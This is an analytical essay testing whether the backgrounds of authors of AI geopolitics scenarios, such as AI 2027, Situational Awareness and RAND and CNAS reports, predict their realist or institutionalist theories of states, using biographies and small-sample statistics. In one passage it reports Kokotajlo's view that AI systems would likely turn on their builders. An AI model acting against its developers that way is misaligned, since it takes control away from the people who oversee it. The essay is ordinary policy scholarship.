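If a good survey found that security professionals were more realist than AI researchers of the same age, sex and nationality, there would be three main explanations, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | When the difference appears | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and work change people's beliefs | After they join | Question the same people before and after they join, along with similar people who never join |
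| People choose careers that suit their beliefs | Before they apply | Compare applicants with classmates who apply elsewhere |
| Employers prefer people with certain beliefs | Between application and hiring | Compare successful and rejected applicants with similar qualifications |

Rathbun could not separate these explanations because he had only one survey, taken at one time. Scholars' theories may even shape their politics. He doubts this, since political values usually form long before people study international relations theory in graduate school. He cites Fosse, Freese and Gross, who found that people with liberal values choose academia partly because of its liberal reputation.

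That evidence of career choice concerns political values rather than beliefs about states. A new student may have firm opinions about taxes but none about the balance of power. The student's values could make one professor's theory more appealing than another's, and the student's beliefs about states would then depend on both the values and the course.

In an example with invented numbers, researchers ask people whether a rival would secretly break an AI treaty, then divide any gap in the answers among the three explanations.

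| Group | Share who say yes |
|---|---|
| All graduates | 30% |
| Applicants for security jobs | 40% |
| People hired | 45% |
| The same people five years later | 55% |

Career choice accounts for the first 10 points and hiring for the next 5. The last 10 points might come from training and work, but a war or a spy scandal could have changed everyone's views during those years. If the share among similar rejected applicants rose by 4 points over the same period, about 6 of those 10 points would be due to training and work.

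The researchers would have to keep surveying people after they leave. Suppose an agency hires 200 people, of whom 90 say yes and 110 say no. If half of those who say no resign and everyone else stays, the share who say yes rises from 45 to 62 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. In a survey of serving officials, this would look like an effect of training. Comparing new recruits with veterans has the same weakness, and the two groups also belong to different generations.

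Random assignment would give stronger evidence about the effect of training. When too many students apply for a course on nuclear strategy, the university could admit them by lottery and survey both admitted and rejected students a year later. It could also randomly assign students to realist or institutionalist teachers. Either experiment would isolate the effect of a course, but not the effect of a long career, such as 20 years in the Pentagon.

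To test whether hiring favors certain beliefs, researchers could ask recruiters to rate fictional applicants who have identical qualifications but express different views about China. Employers may also select for beliefs without meaning to. American security agencies generally hire only citizens, while American AI companies also employ many Chinese nationals. If the two workforces disagreed about China, citizenship might explain more of the difference than anything they learned at work.

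Researchers could separate the effects of training from those of employment by surveying people such as computer scientists in government and political scientists at AI companies. If the computer scientists in government think like other officials, either their jobs changed their views or they already differed from most computer scientists. Researchers would need a record of what these computer scientists believed before they joined to tell which.

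## Do the authors' backgrounds predict the theories in their scenarios?

Nobody has surveyed the writers of AI scenarios about how states behave, so any test has to compare their published biographies with the labels on their documents. Three hypotheses seem plausible:

- Security professionals lean realist, because they spend their careers planning for what hostile governments might do.
- Effective altruists lean institutionalist, because they want to help people in every country and so look for rules that protect all sides.
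- AI researchers let the technology decide. They argue at length about what AI will be able to do and expect governments to react accordingly.

Each hypothesis describes a tendency, so a single exception would not refute it. The documents give little support to the first two. The third fits the AI researchers well, but it also fits most trained international relations theorists.

### Who the authors are

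The AI Futures Project publishes biographies of most of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo adds on the project's blog that he gave up a philosophy PhD to work on AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner describes his career on his website.

| Author | Training | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Philosophy (unfinished PhD) | AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk, then governance research at OpenAI |
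| Thomas Larsen | Not stated | Safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; founded the Center for AI Policy |
| Eli Lifland | Not stated | Forecasting and research on AI robustness |
| Romeo Dean | Computer science, Harvard | Fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy |
| Brendan Halstead | Mathematics, MIT (unfinished) | Fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy |
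| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics and mathematics-statistics, Columbia | Economic research at Oxford, FTX's philanthropic fund, OpenAI, then his own investment firm |

None of these six biographies mentions a degree in international relations or a job in national security. The label "AI researcher" also covers people with different backgrounds. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both worked at OpenAI, but Kokotajlo had studied philosophy and Aschenbrenner had studied economics.

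Only Aschenbrenner has a documented tie to effective altruism. The encyclopedia article *Leopold Aschenbrenner* reports that he co-founded Columbia's effective altruism chapter and worked for the FTX Future Fund, an effective altruist philanthropic initiative. A shared employer, a grant or a podcast interview does not show that someone belongs to a movement, so the code for the other five is "unclear" rather than "no".

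The next table adds the other documents. Where a set of futures has no single label, it gives the most common one.

| Document | Authors' positions | Organisation and known funders | Kind | Main label, then secondary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Former OpenAI researcher, now an investor | Independent | Forecast and recommendation | Offensive realist, liberal |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | AI safety researcher and two technology executives | Several | Forecast and recommendation | Defensive realist, institutionalist |
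| *AI 2027* | AI governance, safety and forecasting researchers, and a blogger | AI Futures Project (Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large donor) | Forecast | Offensive realist, defensive realist |
| *AI 2040* | Mostly the same people | The same | Recommendation | Defensive realist, institutionalist |
| Draft agreements to halt superintelligence | AI safety researchers | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Recommendation | Institutionalist |
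| Eight futures for AGI | Policy researchers | RAND (supporters' gifts and operating income) | Exploratory set | Realist in four of eight |
| August 2025 paper on cooperation with China | Policy researchers | RAND | Recommendation | Institutionalist, defensive realist |
| *Superpowers and AGI* | Security researcher | CNAS | Analysis and recommendation | Realist, institutionalist |
| Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds | Former national security adviser and a law student who built AI for the government | Independent | Exploratory set | Realist in six of eight |
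| *AI National Security Scenarios* | Governance researchers | CIGI, with the Canadian government as co-host | Exploratory set and recommendation | Institutionalist, defensive realist |
| *Advanced AI* | Policy researchers | Centre for Future Generations | Exploratory set | Mixed |

### How much can eight documents show?

Eight documents allow a rough test of whether security professionals lean realist. The security group consists of the two RAND documents in the table, the CNAS report, and Sullivan and Feldman's essay. The AI group consists of *Situational Awareness*, the draft agreements, the AI Futures Project's two scenarios counted as one document, and a 2025 paper by AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The Brundage paper's main label is institutionalist. *Superintelligence Strategy* belongs to neither group because its authors come from both fields.

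Three of the four security documents are mainly realist, compared with two of the four AI documents. Five realist documents cannot be split more evenly between the two groups, so the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven is 1 (Fisher's exact test). The sample therefore gives no evidence of a link between authors' backgrounds and the theories in their scenarios.

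Even a perfect match would be weak evidence in a smaller sample. If three of six documents are realist, and each of two professions produced three of the six, there are 20 possible sets of realist documents. In two of those sets, all three documents come from one profession, so the probability of a perfect match by chance is 2/20, or 10%.

| Documents from each profession | Result | Arrangements at least this uneven | Two-sided p |
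|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Perfect match | 2 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | Perfect match | 2 of 70 | 0.03 |
| 4 | One exception in each profession | 34 of 70 | 0.49 |

With four documents from each profession, a perfect match between profession and theory is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but one exception in each group would leave almost no evidence of a link. Reasonable coders could easily disagree about two of the labels, including the one for *AI 2040*.

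If three-quarters of security professionals and half of AI researchers wrote mainly realist scenarios, a study would need about 55 independent documents from each profession to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer detailed scenarios exist, so examining individual cases closely is more useful than running another test.

### An effective altruist who wants to win

Aschenbrenner counts against the hypothesis that effective altruists lean institutionalist. He has the clearest tie to the movement of any author in the table, yet he wrote one of the table's two offensive realist documents. Counting Kokotajlo and his co-authors as effective altruists would not strengthen the hypothesis, because both of their scenarios are mainly realist.

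One author cannot represent a movement, and Aschenbrenner may be unusual. He also had other influences. He studied and researched economics, then spent what Fortune (2025) called a controversial year at OpenAI, which fired him. Two months later he published his essays, which helped him start a hedge fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. As an investor, he had a reason to predict rapid AI progress, but that does not explain why he thinks a treaty with China would fail.

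His case also shows that the same moral aim can fit more than one theory. Someone who wants to protect billions of people might support a treaty if they thought inspectors could enforce it, or an American victory if they thought China would cheat. Effective altruists can share a view of how much a catastrophe matters without sharing a theory of how governments behave.

### One team, two scenarios

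*AI 2027* has five authors, and four of them also wrote *AI 2040*. The American president refuses a treaty in *AI 2027* but proposes one in *AI 2040*, which was published 15 months later. The four had the same training and earlier jobs when they wrote both scenarios, so their backgrounds cannot explain the difference.

The change in purpose is a better explanation, though it was not the only change. Scott Alexander was no longer a listed author, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt had joined, and American and Chinese officials had begun talking about AI risks again. But these other changes don't affect a comparison within *AI 2040*, where the same authors recommend a deal but say that a race is the most likely outcome.

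Kokotajlo's comments to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) suggest why he can recommend an outcome he does not expect. He compares the proposed deal to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which he describes as an example of a leading power restraining itself. He thinks a leader in AI has better reasons for restraint than a nuclear power does, because nuclear weapons seldom threaten their owner and are little use for seizing power at home. He thinks that AI systems, under current conditions, would more likely than not turn on the people who built them.

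These are beliefs about AI, so he did not need a new theory of states to recommend a treaty.

### Mixed authors and a divided institution

*Superintelligence Strategy* shows why a document's label can be hard to trace to a profession. Eric Schmidt, one of its two technology executives, also led the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence for nearly three years (AI Today, 2025). The paper is mainly defensive realist, which would support the security hypothesis if Schmidt had supplied its view of states, but nothing in the paper shows that he did. Hendrycks put more weight on cooperation in a later reply to critics, which he wrote without Schmidt or Wang, but he may just have been answering the critics' objections.

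RAND is a better test of whether an employer shapes its authors' theories, because so many of its researchers have written about the same subject. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* includes technologists, strategists, economists and political scientists, who disagree about how dangerous the contest with China is and what to do about it.

If working at RAND gave people a theory of states, its publications should agree more than they do. For instance, in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) recall how September 11, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset the plans of three presidents. Two months later, RAND published a paper in which its researcher Karl Mueller advised the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential, since a frightened rival might attack. The two positions are compatible, because a government can prepare for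 the worst without advertising it, but they would lead officials to say very different things in public. Root's game theory adds a third approach, in which rivals cooperate only once shared dangers have built up.

### What trained theorists wrote

Mueller's paper appeared in a September 2025 volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The editors commissioned five papers on the race to AGI. Five of the six contributors are political scientists, and the sixth is Brundage. The volume therefore offers a comparison group of people who study the behaviour of states professionally. A single coder assigned the labels below.

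| Author | When AGI might arrive | Main danger | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah Kreps | In 15 to 30 years | Uncertainty before it arrives | Institutionalist, defensive realist |
| Miles Brundage | By the end of 2027, for work on computers | Companies and countries cutting corners | Institutionalist, defensive realist |
| James Fearon | No estimate | Weapons and propaganda in many hands | Defensive realist, institutionalist |
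| Karl Mueller | In the 2030s or later | Attacks on a rival's AI industry | Defensive realist |
| Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe | Early to mid-2030s | Military AI that looks civilian | Institutionalist, realist |

Kreps starts from Jervis's security dilemma. Governments cannot count a rival's algorithms as they can count its missiles, so they assume the worst. She compares this with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that rapid progress could be safer than slow progress if governments could follow it by monitoring published tests and chip and electricity use. AGI might also help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Governments could keep their own systems but agree on common ways to test them and compare their forecasts.

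Kreps concedes that a government might hide its work while its rival was open. Another problem is that better information reassures a government only if the news is good. A government that learned for certain that its rival was a year from an unbeatable lead would have more reason to attack than one that was unsure.

Brundage thinks speed is the problem. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies that once held back new models for months now often give outside testers only days or weeks to examine them. He fears countries will behave the same way. One possible result is a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate a conflict before people can understand it.

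He proposes common safety standards, a system for checking compliance, and penalties for cheating. Countries could agree to keep people in control of AI, protect the most capable models from theft, and stop terrorists from getting help with biological weapons. Inspectors could start by tracking AI chips. Penalties would range from losing access to chips to the threat of military action. The plan is mainly institutionalist, though it relies on force as a last resort.

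Fearon rejects the claim that AGI could change world politics as much as nuclear weapons did, and he cites both *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* as examples of it. To undo nuclear deterrence, a country would need either to destroy all of an enemy's weapons at once or to stop almost all of them from arriving. To destroy them, it would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb, and it could never rehearse the attack. The defender could also add decoys or move its weapons at random. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough to stop the weapons from arriving, because an enemy could smuggle bombs into the country's cities.

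His example is North Korea, whose nuclear weapons protect it from invasion even though it has a tiny economy and about 2 per cent of China's population. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, war between great powers resembled a wrestling match, which the stronger side could expect to win. Now it resembles an auction in which governments bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can prevail if it cares more about the outcome.

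If Fearon is right, reaching AGI second would not be fatal, and most of Aschenbrenner's case for racing fails. Fearon does worry that individuals and small groups could use AGI to make biological weapons or spread distrust. He thinks the United States and China might cooperate against the biological weapons threat, although medically useful research would be hard to monitor.

Mueller is more interested in what leaders believe about AGI than in what it could do. He argues that a race would cause a war only if it gave leaders a reason to attack and deterrence then failed. Most writers concentrate on the reason to attack, so he examines deterrence. A government can protect its AI industry, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival benefits for leaving it alone. These methods can conflict, because a country cannot both protect its data centres from attack and leave them exposed to reassure its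 rival. Threats of retaliation work poorly against secret sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

He considers the possibility that China wants to copy American progress, not stop it. He finds it remarkable that so many writers expect breathtaking changes in technology but no change in the rivalry between the United States and China. This is the closest any contributor comes to constructivism, although new leaders or incentives could also improve relations without changing how either country sees the other.

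Vaynman and Volpe doubt that governments can limit AI itself. Inspectors who examined an advanced AI model might learn military and commercial secrets, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's other weapons. They would therefore try to keep military AI easy to recognise, for example by requiring special hardware or digital markers. They compare this with the Cold War, when missiles and space rockets at first used similar launch sites, but by the 1970s governments kept missiles in hardened silos and space rockets above ground.

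In Vaynman and Volpe's scenario, a "cartel" of leading states and companies would set the rules and deny advanced military AI to outsiders who ignored them. Companies would join to keep their customers. American chemical firms similarly supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. The scenario's secondary label is realist because powerful members would impose stricter terms on everyone else. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel would fail if one country gained a large, sudden advantage by cheating or by reaching AGI first.

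Of the four papers by political scientists, two are mainly institutionalist and two are mainly defensive realist, so training in international relations evidently does not lead to one theory. None of the four is offensive realist. However, the editors invited people with different perspectives, so neither the even split nor the absence of offensive realism shows what political scientists in general believe.

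Brundage also disagrees sharply with Vaynman and Volpe, although they share a main label. He wants a verification system modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and they call such proposals for AI "fundamentally flawed". All three think that selfish governments might accept checks that were useful and not too intrusive, but they disagree about what inspectors could learn from AI systems and data centres.

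### Do AI researchers let the technology decide?

Some evidence supports this hypothesis. Kokotajlo and colleagues supported *AI 2027* with five research supplements, none about how governments behave. *Situational Awareness* begins its case for American leadership with a claim about military technology. An OpenAI paper on international security likewise starts from AI's characteristics, such as how fast it spreads and when it could upset deterrence. Its authors had talked to national security experts, so this approach is not limited to people who know only about AI.

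Friedman finds the same habit in *AI 2040*. He says that it replaces an account of national interests with an "awakening" theory of politics, in which Chinese leaders will change their policy once they understand what AGI means. The theory also appears in *AI 2027*, where a chapter on China's decision to join the race is titled "China Wakes Up". Aschenbrenner expects the same change in Beijing.

Yet some security professionals also predict an awakening. Sullivan and Feldman think China would probably start racing as soon as the United States reached superintelligence. And the political scientists rely on assumptions about technology as much as the AI researchers do. Fearon's conclusion depends on how hard it is to find submarines, and Vaynman and Volpe's depends on how closely military software resembles civilian software. The political scientists reach different conclusions from the AI researchers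 partly because they expect less of AI.

Authors differ more clearly in how openly they defend their assumptions about states. Kreps names the theory she is using, Mueller builds on deterrence theory, and Vaynman and Volpe state that they assume continued rivalry but not inevitable conflict. *AI 2027* leaves readers to work out why the White House refuses a treaty. Training may therefore be a better predictor of whether authors argue for their premises than of what those premises are. Form also matters, because an essay has more room for such arguments than a story does. Aschenbrenner, who is not a political scientist, explained in an essay why he expects treaties to fail.

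### Why related documents count for less

Fisher's test assumes that the documents are independent, but four people worked on both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, so any peculiarity in their thinking could affect both scenarios. Treating them as two separate realist documents by AI researchers would count some of the same evidence twice.

Links between authors at different organisations are easier to miss. Brundage has written about verification with Aaron Scher, lead author of one of the draft agreements to halt superintelligence, and about regulation with Duncan Cass-Beggs of CIGI. All three wrote documents whose main label is institutionalist. Thomas Larsen, lead author of *AI 2040*, used to work at the institute that published Scher's agreement. Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists Brundage and Kokotajlo as advisers. RAND's eight futures share four authors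 with an earlier RAND paper, *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), so including that paper in the sample would add little.

Statisticians can estimate how much such links reduce a sample. If n documents come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between labels within a group, the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent documents. With invented figures, eight documents in four pairs with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 8 / 1.8, or about 4.4. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI scenarios. People who write together may influence each other, or they may have chosen each other because they already agreed.

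### Other things that could explain the labels

A document's purpose predicts its label better than its authors' backgrounds do. Except for *Situational Awareness* and Mueller's paper, every document here that advises governments has institutionalist as its main or secondary label, whether its authors work on AI or security. *AI 2027*, the only pure forecast in the table, has no institutionalist label. One forecast is a very small sample, but its authors' later recommendation is a good reason to think that its purpose explains the missing label.

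The intended readers probably affect what authors count as success more than they affect which theory the authors use. The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040* as a recommendation to American policymakers, who are also the main readers of the CNAS report and RAND's eight futures. *AI 2040* recommends letting China catch up in AI research, while the other two recommend protecting America's lead.

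Funding explains little, because some of the same money supports very different views. The Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a main funder of the AI Futures Project. Perry World House and RAND also list him as a donor to the RAND initiative behind their volume, along with Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Founders Pledge. The documents from the AI Futures Project and RAND include offensive realist, defensive realist and institutionalist ones. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. Donors could still affect which subjects people study, and a donor who worries about superintelligence is more likely to pay for a scenario about it than for one in which AI progress stalls.

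Some evidence suggests that authors' nationality predicts their theories. The report from Canada's CIGI is mainly institutionalist, and Özcan and colleagues in Europe include a future in which international licensing works. But the American documents range from offensive realist to institutionalist. Aschenbrenner, who grew up in Germany, argues for American leadership more forcefully than any of the American-born officials and researchers. Birthplace may therefore matter less than where authors live and whom they are trying to persuade.

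Publication date is harder to dismiss as a predictor. The only two documents with offensive realism as their main label appeared by April 2025. Authors may have become more cautious as critics pointed out that a bid for dominance could provoke sabotage or war. However, Katzke and Futerman had already made a defensive realist case against racing in 2024, and the later reports by CNAS and by Sullivan and Feldman are realist without making clear which type. Two offensive realist documents are also too few to show a trend.
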